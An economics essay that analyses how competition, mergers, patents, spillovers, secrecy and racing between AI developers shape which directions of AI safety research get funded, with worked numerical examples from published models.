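When many researchers choose among many problems, each considers the average reward per person working on a problem, while a planner considers how much one more person would add. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's standard case, discoveries arrive at random, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. Under competition, the number of researchers on a problem then rises linearly with the problem's value once that value passes a minimum. In the efficient allocation, the number rises only with the square root of the value, and some researchers work on problems that competing researchers would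 ignore. Under one assumption about how values are distributed, the efficient allocation creates up to about 20% more value than competition does.

That figure leaves out what happens after researchers solve a problem and move to another. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses can then be much larger, partly because moving takes effort and a success on a crowded problem forces many researchers to move. Competitors also hurry too much. A planner can leave a valuable problem for later, knowing it will still be there, but a competing researcher gets little benefit from waiting because somebody else may solve it first.

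Their paper gives a two-period example with one problem worth 3 and another worth 1. One researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. In a single period, putting both researchers on the valuable problem is as good as splitting them up. Over two periods, splitting them up at the start is slightly better, for a total value of 2.55 rather than 2.5, but competing researchers still both begin with the valuable problem. The argument for splitting them up is weaker when someone must solve a safety problem before developers release a particular system, because waiting would then be harmful.

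An attractive problem need not be important. Hopenhayn and Squintani count problems that are easy or cheap to work on as attractive, so crowding can favour small improvements over ambitious research. They also cite a model by Lee (2020) in which a valuable problem attracts too few researchers, rather than too many, when it is harder than the alternative. The bias they describe may disappear if researchers can switch problems freely and never duplicate effort, because it would then be efficient for everyone to solve the most valuable problem first and move on to the next.

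Like Dasgupta and Maskin, Hopenhayn and Squintani compare competitors with a planner. They assume many tiny competitors, so the result applies most directly to individual researchers or small laboratories. A large developer with several teams would take into account the rewards its teams took from each other, but would still ignore the losses it caused other developers.

A merger might therefore reduce crowding without fixing other problems. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) models firms that divide research between projects that differ in profit and in value to society. As Hopenhayn and Squintani summarize the results, firms put too much into the project with the higher expected profit and too little into the one that society needs more. A merger eases the overinvestment but not the underinvestment.

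### Does credit for being first spread researchers out?

Scientists often care about credit as well as money, and credit goes mainly to whoever makes a discovery first. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the desire for credit can usefully spread scientists across different approaches. If every scientist worked on the approach most likely to be right, nobody would try the others, but a scientist who wants credit may prefer a less promising approach with fewer competitors. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that giving all the credit to the first discoverer suits science because society gains little when someone repeats a discovery.

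Dasgupta and Maskin agree that priority is the prize in science, but conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". An example shows how both views can be right. Suppose ten researchers can each choose between two directions. The first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 30%, and they cannot both be right. Each researcher on the right direction has an independent 20% chance of finding the solution. If several find it, each is equally likely to be first and take the credit.

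If all ten researchers choose the more promising direction, the chance that somebody finds the solution is 54%, and each has a 5.4% chance of getting the credit. One of them moves to the other direction, because a researcher working there alone would have a 6% chance. No one else follows, because two researchers there would have a 5.4% chance each, while the nine on the first direction have 5.8%. The overall chance of success rises to 58%. The desire for credit has therefore spread the researchers out, but less than the best division of seven and three, which would give a 62% chance of success.

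Researchers inside one large developer could also compete for credit, with the same effect, if they could choose their own topics and publish their results. Several developers would not produce this effect if managers assigned the topics and kept the results secret.

How valuable an innovation must be to earn a reward also affects whether competitors spread out. *Patentability Requirements and the Direction of Innovation* (Manenti and Sandrini, 2025) models two firms that first choose a direction and then decide how much to invest in it. When firms can patent innovations of little value, they tend to invest in overlapping technologies, while stricter requirements may lead them into different areas. Patents may matter little in safety research, but easy credit for small improvements could also lead competitors to do overlapping work.

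### When ending duplication helps

A merged firm may also discover more by duplicating less. Denicolò and Polo show in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* that a merged firm may do better by dividing its research spending unevenly between its laboratories, and that mergers can then increase innovation. The economists Federico, Langus and Valletti had found that mergers reduce innovation in the same model, but they considered only cases in which the firm divides its spending evenly.

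Suppose two firms each run a laboratory with an independent 40% chance of making the same discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the firms merge, close one laboratory and give its budget to the other, the remaining laboratory may have a 70% chance. In that case, the merger raises the chance of discovery even though fewer laboratories are trying.

According to Denicolò and Polo, this is more likely when the returns to extra spending fall slowly, when the firms' projects are highly correlated, or when the innovation is very valuable. If the two laboratories in the example always succeeded or failed together, having both would give only a 40% chance of success, so even a modest benefit from pooling their budgets would justify closing one. The value of the innovation may matter because firms spend more on valuable innovations, which makes it more likely that both will succeed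 and one success will be redundant.

These conditions may hold for some safety research. Two developers that run small versions of the same experiment might learn more from a single large one, especially if the method behaves differently in large models. However, closing one laboratory would leave nobody to check the other's results independently, a drawback that the economic model leaves out.

Brunner and colleagues find that a merger can also help when firms can borrow only at high interest, because the money saved on duplicate projects can pay for directions that neither firm could afford alone. They show that a joint venture can bring the same benefit while the firms keep competing for customers.

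### When a rival's success makes no difference

In Letina's model, competitors spread out because a firm earns more if it succeeds alone than if a rival also succeeds. But an AI developer can still benefit from safety research after a rival has succeeded, perhaps just as much.

Suppose that each of two developers gains 40 from finding the right direction, whatever happens to the other. With the same 100 directions as before, the two cut-offs are now equal. Both developers pursue only the 40 cheapest directions, so the industry covers 40% of the directions and duplicates all of that research. A single developer serving both groups of customers would gain 80 and cover 80%, so competition would halve the variety of research in this case.

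Competition widens the range again if the safer developer wins customers from its rival. Suppose a developer gains 90 when it alone succeeds, because most of its rival's customers move to it, and 40 when both succeed. The two developers would cover 90 directions and duplicate 40 of them. The benefit of competition therefore depends on whether customers can tell which developer is safer and care enough to switch.

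Differences between developers can also create variety. In Letina's main model, all firms face the same costs, but one developer may have more experience with interpretability and another with scalable oversight. In the case where each developer gains 40 regardless of its rival, suppose that the directions cheapest for one are the costliest for the other. Each would pursue a different 40 directions, so together they would cover 80. A single developer that gained 80 and kept both sets of skills would cover all 100, since no direction would cost it more than about 0.5. If it kept only one set of skills, it would cover 80, the same as the two competitors.

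## When does a developer enter a direction to keep rivals out?

In the models discussed so far, a firm pursues a direction to use what it finds. It might also do so to stop a rival from finding it first. A dominant firm with little to gain from an innovation may still lose a lot if another firm makes it, and the replacement effect does not account for that loss.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. In their model, as Gilbert describes it, a monopolist and a possible entrant both invest in a new technology, and whoever invests more is certain to get the patent. This works like an auction, so the question is how much each would bid. The entrant would bid up to the profit it could earn with the patent, E. The monopolist would bid up to the difference between its profit if it gets the patent, M, and its profit if it has to compete with the entrant, I. The monopolist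 therefore wins if

M − I > E, or M > I + E.

This usually holds, because two competitors push down each other's prices and together earn less than one monopolist.

Suppose a monopolist earns 90 now and would earn 100 with the new technology. If the entrant gets the patent, the monopolist earns 30 and the entrant 45. The entrant would bid up to 45 and the monopolist up to 70, even though the technology would add only 10 to the monopolist's profit. The other 60 is the value of keeping the entrant out, so the monopolist would outbid the entrant even if it had no use for the technology. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) call it shelving when a firm holds a patent that it neither uses nor licenses.

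The monopolist loses this advantage if the innovation is drastic. The entrant would then take the whole market and earn the full 100, so both would bid the same amount.

### When pre-emption fails

Gilbert lists several assumptions behind the result. The patent must go to the highest bidder with near certainty, it must block every way into the market, and the entrant must be unable to bargain with the monopolist afterwards.

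Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that pre-emptive patenting disappears if firms can sell their patents. In the example, an entrant with the patent could sell it to the monopolist for any price between 45 and 70, and both would be better off than if they competed. Whichever firm can do the research more cheaply then does it. One firm still ends up controlling the market, but it doesn't need to do the research itself to keep others out.

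Uncertainty also weakens the motive to keep rivals out. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) modelled a contest in which spending more raises a firm's chance of success but does not guarantee it. She found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger, and so wins the patent less than half the time.

This can happen because, in the example, the entrant might not get the patent even if the monopolist doesn't, and the monopolist would then go on earning 90. If the entrant has a 10% chance of succeeding, the patent is worth 16 to the monopolist and 45 to the entrant. The monopolist values it more than the entrant does only if the entrant's chance is above about 58%.

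According to Gilbert, Reinganum's result holds for drastic innovations and some others, but a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one.

Pre-emption is also less attractive when several firms already share the market. Suppose four developers earn 25 each, and a fifth would reduce this to 20 each. Any one developer would gain 5 from keeping the newcomer out, but the newcomer would gain 20 from getting in. The four together would gain 20 from keeping it out, but each would prefer that another paid to do so. Gilbert cites a related result by John Vickers, in which a newcomer values a patent that cuts costs slightly more highly than any of several existing firms does.

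A firm with a head start may be able to pre-empt rivals without outbidding them. In some of the models that Gilbert reviews, a firm is certain to succeed once it has done enough research, so a rival that falls too far behind gives up, and the leader can then pursue the direction alone without hurrying. When success depends more on luck, a follower can catch up, and in some models it even spends more than the leader. A large lead in a direction such as interpretability might push other developers towards different ones, but only if they thought coming second was worth little.

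### Two races at once

Farrell and colleagues extend the idea to a choice between directions. In their model, two firms each divide their effort between directions A and B, and at most one firm can win the patent in each direction. The resulting methods do the same job equally well, and a patent on one does not stop a rival from using the other. A firm earns M if it has at least one method and its rival has none. If each firm has one method, each earns D, and 2D is less than M.

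Let M be 100 and D be 30. Suppose a firm has won A, and its rival will win B unless the firm wins it first. If the firm wins B, it earns 100 instead of 30, a gain of 70. If the rival had won A, winning B would give the firm only 30 instead of nothing. B is therefore worth more than twice as much to a firm that already has a working method as to one that has none.

Society, by contrast, benefits most from B when A is likely to fail, because a second method that does the same job adds nothing once the first one works. If B has an independent 50% chance of working, it raises the chance that at least one method works by 45 percentage points when A has a 10% chance, but by only 5 points when A has a 90% chance. Pre-emption can therefore produce more variety than is efficient, because a firm protecting its profit may put more into B as A becomes more likely to work, even though B is then less useful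 to society.

The desire to keep rivals out may also lead a firm to spread its effort too thinly. Suppose ten researchers working on one direction have a 60% chance of success, while five have a 20% chance. Splitting the ten evenly between two directions lowers the chance of at least one success to 36%. Farrell and colleagues find that a firm may still split its effort in such cases to keep its rival out of both directions. If a patent could not shut anyone out, the firm would specialize, which would be efficient here.

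The result is less general than their paper suggests. A firm's expected profit before research costs is

M[a₁(1 − b₂) + b₁(1 − a₂) − a₁b₁] + D[a₁b₂ + b₁a₂],

where a₁ and a₂ are the two firms' chances of winning A, and b₁ and b₂ are their chances of winning B. Farrell and colleagues' formula omits the term −a₁b₁, so a firm that wins both races receives the monopoly profit twice. From that formula they conclude that effort on A always raises the return to effort on B. With the profit counted once, this is true only if a firm's extra effort mostly takes success away from its rival, rather than producing a discovery that nobody would otherwise have made. With M at 100 and D at 30, more than about 71% of any increase in a firm's chance of winning must come at its rival's expense.

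Developers therefore have the strongest motive to pre-empt rivals in directions where somebody is likely to succeed soon. The motive is weak in exploratory research, where if one developer doesn't succeed, most likely nobody will. Much safety research is exploratory in this sense.

Research on both A and B is not wasteful if safe systems need several layers of protection. But a developer that won both patents could stop its rivals from using either layer. If it did, the industry's research on both directions would make only that developer's systems safer.

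### Making research expensive for rivals

A developer can hinder its rivals without a patent. Farrell and colleagues note that if a research input is scarce, a firm can expand its work in a direction to drive up the input's price. Its rivals then do less research in that direction and are less likely to succeed.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) argues that it is more credible than selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, partly because it can work without driving the competitor out of business. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) describes an early example from 1968, when the economist Oliver Williamson showed how higher negotiated wages for key personnel could put rivals at a disadvantage. A legal case against an American mining firm prompted his analysis.

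Experienced safety researchers could be a scarce input of this kind, but bidding up their pay may cost a large developer more than it costs its rival. Suppose a large developer employs 60 specialists and a small one employs 20, all paid $1.3 million a year. The large developer hires another 20, which pushes everyone's pay up to $1.5 million. The small developer's costs rise by $4 million a year. The large one pays $30 million for its new staff and $12 million in raises for the 60 it already had. If it did not need the new researchers, it is spending $42 million to raise its rival's costs by $4 million. The strategy looks better if the developer can pay more to new recruits alone, or if losing a few key people would end the rival's project.

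When one developer buys up an input, the effect on the variety of safety research depends on how specialized that input is. If the developer hires most of the experts in interpretability, others may turn to directions that need different skills. Computing power is useful in almost every direction, so a shortage would probably make rivals cut back in all of them, starting with their least promising projects. Developers also need computing power to train and run their products, so one that bought more than it needed would probably be trying to hold back rivals' products. The damage to rivals' safety research would be a side effect.

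It is also hard to tell this strategy from ordinary competition. A developer that hires researchers because it wants their work also raises the wages that other employers pay. *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop, 2005) treats buying more of an input as anticompetitive only when the purpose and effect are to gain or keep market power, and a large hiring budget does not show that purpose.

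### Have AI developers tried to keep rivals out?

Patents are the clearest record, and they give little support to the idea that developers use them to keep rivals out of alignment research. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examined 69 groups of related patent filings owned by OpenAI, including 49 that OpenAI had filed itself, and found none on alignment methods. Anthropic owned about 17 groups but had apparently filed only one itself, which covers an AI agent that operates software. PatentVest sells patent services and its analysis is not academic research, but it lists the filings, so others can check them.

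Some of OpenAI's patents cover safety features. One describes a system for detecting sexual, hateful or violent content, and another removes personal information from text. A patent on text editing includes a step for "aligning the language model" in one of its legal claims. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), from the intellectual property blog The IPKat, reproduces the claim and explains that a product infringes a claim only if it has every feature listed in it. This claim also lists a particular way of editing text, so it does not give OpenAI control over alignment in general.

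This evidence has two large gaps. Patent filings usually stay secret for about 18 months, so in July 2026 PatentVest could not see most of what OpenAI had filed since early 2025. Its figures also don't cover Google DeepMind, whose policy may differ.

OpenAI's plans for its patents are less clear. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use them only defensively, but the pledge does not protect anyone who brings a claim against OpenAI or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A competitor might worry about how broadly OpenAI would read that last phrase. Crouch (2024), writing on the patent-law blog Patently-O, argues that such ambiguities may make the pledge more of a public relations move than a meaningful commitment. The IPKat notes that OpenAI sought unusually fast approval for some patents, which would make sense if OpenAI wanted to enforce them or use them in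 licensing negotiations, but the IPKat calls this speculation.

Pre-emptive patenting seems to be profitable in some other industries. Ceccagnoli found that patenting substitutes for existing technologies before competitors could helped established firms profit from their research, especially firms with market power or facing new entrants. He noted that few studies had tested the theory. The strategy can therefore work where patents are useful, but they may not be useful for alignment methods.

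**Hiring and acquisitions.** The claim that developers recruit safety researchers to weaken their rivals is conjecture. The models show when this could be profitable, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. Stronger evidence would be a contract that stopped researchers from working for a competitor, or internal documents that gave a rival's loss as a reason for an offer. Similarly, a developer might buy a safety team to expand its own work or to stop others from using the team, and the purchase alone does not show which. If the buyer then ended the team's project, as firms in some other industries have done, that would be stronger evidence of the second motive.

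A developer could also try to make its own safety method a legal requirement. Suppose complying would cost the developer 5, because it already uses the method, and would cost each rival 20. The developer might support the rule even if other methods worked just as well. The rule would probably reduce variety, since rivals would have to move researchers from their own directions to the required one. A rule that specified a result, such as a maximum failure rate, would let rivals choose their own methods.

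This explanation of AI developers' behavior is also conjecture. A developer that supports a rule based on its own method may believe that the method works best. Its motives would be easier to judge if it opposed letting rivals meet the same safety target by other methods.

### When the method is public

Developers have published some important safety methods, which leaves much less for a developer to keep from rivals by entering a direction first. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a way to train a harmless AI assistant without human labels identifying harmful outputs. Any competitor could read the paper and try the method. PatentVest notes that OpenAI published its work on training models with human feedback without patenting it, so nobody can now patent what it disclosed.

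In the two-race example, suppose a firm holds the patent on A, and whoever succeeds on B will publish the method for anyone to use. Both firms then have a working method whoever finds B, and each earns 30, so the firm no longer gains 70 by finding B first. It would earn more if nobody found B, but finding and publishing B itself would still give its rival a working method.

A developer can even publish to avoid being shut out. *Publish or Perish* explains that American patent law rejects inventions already described in print, so a firm can publish an idea to stop a rival from patenting it. This keeps the direction open to everyone, including the developer.

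Keeping a method secret gives a developer a head start but, unlike a patent, does not stop rivals from pursuing the same direction. PatentVest concludes that OpenAI tends to patent features that competitors can see and to keep secret some of the methods that they cannot.

Once a developer publishes a method, its rivals may gain as much from it as the developer that paid for the research. If so, the greater risk is that each developer leaves the work to others.

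## Which directions are neglected when the benefits go to others?

Safety research can benefit people who did not pay for it. Rivals can copy a method once they know how it works, and a method that makes a catastrophe less likely protects everyone, including people who never use AI. If there is only one developer, it has no rivals to copy its work, but the public still doesn't pay it for that protection.

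A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that research in some direction costs c and has a probability p of producing a working method. The method would be worth V to all developers together, because they could sell more or spend less. It would also prevent harm of H to the public. A developer captures a share s of the commercial value and would have had to pay for a share λ of the harm. It funds the direction only if

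p(sV + λH) > c.

Society gains from the research whenever p(V + H) > c.

Suppose p is 10%, V is 300, H is 5,000, and developers pay for none of the public harm, so λ is zero. If three equal developers can all use the method whoever finds it, each captures a third of V, and the research is worth 10 to each of them. A single developer captures all of V, so the research is worth 30 to it, compared with 530 to society.

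If the research costs 20, a single developer would fund it and none of the three rivals would. If it costs 100, nobody would fund it, although society would gain more than five times the cost. The three rivals could get around the copying problem by splitting the cost of 20, as in a research joint venture. Splitting a cost of 100 would not help, since the three together gain only 30.

### What copying does to rivals' research

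In Letina's model, rivals try different approaches because a firm that succeeds alone earns extra profit. Copying also weakens this motive, because a rival that can copy the method at once keeps its customers.

The earlier example had 100 directions, each with a 1% chance of success and a cost of up to 1. Suppose two developers earn 50 each without a new safety method and 60 each if both have it. If only one has it, it earns 100 and its rival earns 20. Without copying, a developer gains 50 by succeeding alone and 40 by matching a successful rival. The two therefore cover 50 directions and duplicate 40 of them.

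If copying is free and immediate, any success leaves both developers with 60, so the one that paid for the research gains only 10. Together they cover 10 directions and duplicate none, because neither would pay for something it could copy. A single developer serving the same customers at the same prices would go from 100 to 120 and cover 20 directions. Copying therefore reduces the rivals' coverage by four fifths, from above the single developer's to below it.

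Most real cases lie somewhere between no copying and perfect copying. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how much research two rivals do at each level in between. In their model, firm i does an amount of research xᵢ, and its cost of producing one unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ.

Here A is the cost without any research, xⱼ is the rival's research, and β is the spillover, which runs from 0 (the rival's findings are no use) to 1 (they are as useful as the firm's own). Each further cut in production costs takes more money than the last. After doing their research, the firms choose how much to produce, and the price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each rival then does

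x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)],

where a higher γ makes research more expensive. A monopolist that owns both laboratories does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4bγ − (1 + β)²]

in each of them. With a − A at 100, b at 1 and γ at 4, the formulas give these amounts of research per laboratory:

| Spillover (β) | Two rivals | One owner of both laboratories | Best for firms and customers together |
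|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

As spillovers grow, rivals do less research because each firm's findings also strengthen its competitor, while the monopolist does more because each laboratory's findings are also useful in the other. The monopolist does more research than the rivals once β exceeds about 0.41. The original article got the order wrong for small spillovers, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum under the same title.

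With full spillover, each rival does half as much research as with no spillover, but it can also use everything the other finds, so its production cost still falls by 12.5. The industry misses out on much larger reductions, since a monopolist would cut the cost by 33 and the best possible arrangement would cut it by 100. But the monopolist would also charge more and sell 67 units, compared with the rivals' 75.

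This model treats research as a single amount, with no separate directions. According to the erratum, however, the results of generic, early-stage research are harder to keep to oneself than those of applied development. If so, β differs between directions. Rivalry would favour applied work that a developer can keep inside its own products, and a single developer would have its largest advantage in basic research. In the model, neither rival developers nor a single developer has any reason to prevent harm to outsiders, since even the last column counts only profits and benefits to customers.

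### Does a merger help the neglected direction?

A merger can also change how developers divide their existing researchers among directions. In the model by Moraga-González and colleagues, each firm divides a fixed number of researchers between two directions. At most one firm can succeed in each direction, and it takes all the profit. When a firm moves researchers from one direction to the other, it raises its rivals' chances of success in the first and lowers them in the second.

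After two firms merge, they consider how each one's research affects the other. They move researchers out of the direction with the higher profit relative to its difficulty, because each team there was mostly taking wins from the other. The remaining firms move some researchers into that direction, but not enough to cancel the shift.

Suppose three developers have 100 researchers each. If a total of X researchers work on a direction, the chance that somebody succeeds is X/(X + 100), and each developer's chance of being the winner is proportional to its share of those researchers. The winner earns 200 from a more reliable product or 100 from a method of AI control. In this model, the three developers put 78 of their 300 researchers on control. The number rises to 85 if two of them merge and to 107 if all three laboratories have a single owner.

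Whether the shift is good depends on how much of each direction's value goes to people other than the developers. If success in either direction is worth the same to the rest of society, the best division is 150 researchers each, and every merger brings the industry closer to it. In this case, reliability draws too many people because its developer captures more of its value. But if reliability is worth four times as much as control to the rest of society, only 67 researchers should work on control, and mergers move people the wrong way.

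Moraga-González and colleagues conclude that a merger helps customers when the more profitable direction also captures the larger share of its social value, and hurts them otherwise. The second half is too broad, because a merger does harm only when the more profitable direction captures a much smaller share. For example, if reliability is worth two and a half times as much as control to the rest of society, reliability captures the smaller share. But the best number on control is then 94, so a merger that raises the number from 78 to 85 still helps.

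A single owner would keep working on some low-profit directions that rivals would abandon. If success in control paid only 25, the three rivals would assign no researchers to it, while a single owner would assign 31. The rivals abandon control when it pays less than about a fifth of what reliability pays, and the single owner abandons it only below a sixteenth. Neither would assign researchers to a direction that pays nothing.

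Assuming a fixed number of researchers may make mergers look better than they are. Moraga-González and colleagues find that when firms can also choose how much to spend, a merger reduces total research, although the better mix of research can outweigh the reduction if the cost of extra research rises steeply enough.

### Hidden failures

A developer can stop rivals from copying its methods by keeping its research secret, but secrecy also hides what did not work. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2016) show that firms then repeat each other's dead ends. In their model, two firms start on a risky direction that may lead nowhere, and a second direction is worth less but is certain to work eventually. Each firm sees the other's successes but not its failures or current work.

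A firm that finds the risky direction is a dead end switches to the other one. It keeps the failure secret because its rival would otherwise follow and compete for the same reward. Meanwhile, the rival continues research that cannot succeed.

Secrecy also makes firms give up on good ideas. When a firm hears nothing from its rival, one possible reason is that the rival has failed and moved on. If the firm starts with a belief μ that the direction is good, and its rival gets results at a rate of λ per month, then after t months of silence its belief has dropped to

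μ / [1 + (1 − μ)λt].

A 2013 working-paper version by Akcigit and Liu gives an example based on drug research, in which μ is 17% and the faster firm's rate is 6.5% per month. After 36 months without news, the slower firm thinks the risky direction has only about a 6% chance of being good and leaves, even though its rival may have found nothing wrong with the direction. If the firms shared their results, both would stay until one of them found an answer.

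In this example, the firms together spend 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their failures. The loss is about 12% of what the research could have been worth. Almost all of this loss comes from repeated dead ends, although early departures would count for more if the calculation included patients who wait longer for a drug.

The loss is still about 12% when the safer direction is worth only one dollar more than it costs. Nothing else in the model gives firms a reason to hide or share dead ends, so even a dollar is enough to make them hide. A very small reward for sharing would then be enough to make them share. Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme in which a mediator collects a payment from one firm whenever the other proves that it has reached a dead end. When the safer direction is worth a dollar, payments of 50 and 20 cents are enough.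 When it is worth $10 million, the payments are $4.7 million and $1.8 million. Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, partly because its terms depend on details nobody would know exactly.

A single developer could avoid repeating dead ends if its teams told each other what had failed. Competing safety researchers may also have less reason to hide their failures than competing drug companies do. If one developer's accident would hurt the others, the others benefit when it stops wasting time on a method that does not work.

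Failures are also less clear-cut in safety research than in the model. A method that fails on a small AI model might work on a larger one, or the team might have made a mistake, so a second attempt is partly a useful check. But a developer that abandons a direction because its rivals have stopped talking about it does more damage than in the model, since the direction may still have been promising.

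It is unclear how much this happens among AI developers, because nobody seems to have measured how often they publish safety research that failed. Counting published failures would not be enough, because one would also need the developers' internal project lists to know how many went unpublished. The incentives probably differ by type of failure. A developer gives away little by reporting that a speculative training method did not work, but reporting that a safeguard in its current product does not work may help attackers and alarm customers. Developers would therefore likely be more open about failed ideas than about failed safeguards.

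### Which safety research pays for itself?

Some directions of safety research have much more commercial value than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* contrasts research on hallucinations, where a language model presents invented claims as fact, with research on rare catastrophes. Hallucinations make companies reluctant to use AI for important work such as core banking operations. A developer that solved the problem would win many customers, so competition should encourage a lot of research on it.

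A developer that makes a rare and uncertain disaster less likely can't easily show customers the improvement, and any benefit may come years later. Cristian Trout argues that exploratory research on such risks is neglected for two further reasons. Its results are mostly ideas and algorithms, which spread easily, and most of its cost comes at the start, before anyone knows whether it will work. The upfront cost matters even if nobody can copy the result, because a developer with a third of the market must recover it from a third as many sales as a developer with the whole market would have.

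Trout's argument applies to younger fields where the basic ideas are still unsettled, such as AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities and mechanistic interpretability. It applies most strongly to proposals to rethink how to build AI, for example so that engineers could prove mathematically that a system is safe. It does not apply to all safety research, since developers have invested heavily in refining training on human ratings, which they use in their main products.

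The evidence for a shortage is suggestive at best. Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part.

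But the survey measures opinions, and experts could want more of this research no matter how much developers were already doing. A company might also disband a team because of an internal dispute, or to spread the work across other teams. None of this evidence separates spillovers from other causes, such as managers who doubt that the risks are real. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the article recommends compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

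Resistance to misuse falls between reliability and exploratory work. A business that puts a chatbot on its website does not want strangers to make it produce abuse, and will pay to prevent that. But the victims of a biological attack would mostly not be the developer's customers, and safeguards that block harmless questions may annoy those customers. Developers still do some of this work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The model at the start of this section would not predict this if λ were zero. Either the companies expected to be harmed by an attack themselves, or they cared about more than profit.

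A direction can also become more profitable over time. Training on human ratings began as a research idea for getting AI systems to do what people want, and developers now use it to make products that people will buy. Interpretability could also become profitable if it proved to be a good way to find and fix ordinary faults. A developer might therefore fund exploratory work in the hope of a product it cannot yet describe. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues rated companies' incentives separately for each research direction.

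### When do customers, courts or reputation reward safety?

Developers may already have good reasons to prevent harm. In the model, customers who pay for safety raise V, and courts that make developers pay for damage raise λ. If V and λ were high enough, a developer would fund every direction worth funding, except those it skipped because others could copy the results.

Customers are the most reliable of these when they are also the ones at risk. In the research that Trout reviews, firms generally take more care when buyers can see how safe a product is. If buyers can switch easily between similar products, firms may even spend more on safety than is efficient, because each competes for the others' customers. Copying weakens that motive, as in the example where coverage fell from 50 directions to 10. Buyers of AI can look up how often a system hallucinates, but a business that wants to use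 one throughout its operations has much more trouble judging what could go wrong. People who are not customers cannot put pressure on firms by refusing to buy.

Liability can give developers a reason to fund research that prevents harm to outsiders. Suppose courts make developers pay for 20% of the public harm in the earlier example. A single developer would then avoid a payment of 1,000 if the method worked, so the research would be worth 130 to it, and it would fund the research at a cost of 100. With three developers, each would be responsible for a third of the harm. The research would be worth only about 43 to each, so none would fund it.

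Liability is limited by what a firm owns, which matters most for the worst outcomes. If the single developer in the example had only 500, the research would be worth 80 to it and would no longer go ahead. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this problem. Any developer would be judgment-proof after a disaster that killed millions, and no court would be left to enforce liability after one that ended civilization.

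**Reputation.** An accident can also damage firms that did not cause it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Trout recounts that plant owners realized they were "hostages of each other" and spent years building an industry body to police safety. He considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. AI developers have a similar reason to care about each other's safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption.

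A shared reputation is probably the best reason to think that competitors would share safety methods, and even failures. However, the nuclear industry acted after its accident, and it had federal regulators behind it. Firms that share a reputation are also tempted to rely on each other's caution, a problem a single developer would not have. In several of the models Trout reviews, reputation does less to keep products safe as the number of firms grows.

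Pollution offers a rough test of whether concentrated industries do more to protect outsiders. In 1986, Farber and Martin found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but Trout reports that later research contradicted this finding. Pollution control is also an imperfect comparison for AI safety research, because factories can often buy equipment known to work, while much safety research looks for methods that may not exist.

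Even a developer that expects to pay for a future disaster may put off the research that could prevent it. Trout notes that several leading developers are young companies that have enormous losses and depend on investors who want rapid growth. Such a company may worry more about falling behind a competitor next year than about a lawsuit in ten years.

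## Does a race between developers leave enough resources for many directions?

A developer that fears falling behind its rivals may cut safety research of every kind, including work that nobody else could copy. Economists have modelled this choice between speed and safety, but their models cover the amount of safety research rather than its variety. The two are linked if each direction needs a minimum budget, because a team with too few specialists or too little computing power may never run a conclusive experiment. An industry that spends less on safety may therefore have to pursue fewer directions.

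### How the budget limits the number of directions

Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources and each safety research direction needs at least 5. A single developer that spends 40% on safety can fund eight directions. If four developers have 25 units each and spend 24% on safety, each has 6 units for safety, which is enough for one direction, so together they cover at most four.

In this case, the whole difference comes from the smaller total, since a single developer with 24 units could also fund only four directions. At some other shares, dividing the budget matters too:

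| Share spent on safety | Directions one developer can fund | Most that four developers can fund |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16% | 3 | 0 |
| 24% | 4 | 4 |
| 36% | 7 | 4 |
| 40% | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 12 | 12 |

At 36%, each of the four developers has 9 units, enough for one direction but not two. Together they have 16 units left over, which would be enough for three more directions if they could pool them. Four developers therefore never fund more directions than a single developer would at the same share.

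The competitors do better than a single developer only if they spend a larger share on safety. If the single developer spends 40%, each competitor would have to spend at least 60%. If each competitor spends 24%, they do better if the single developer spends less than 20%.

The four developers also have to choose different directions. If each picked one at random from the single developer's eight, together they would cover 3.3 on average. A race may make developers more likely to choose the same direction, because it is likely to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

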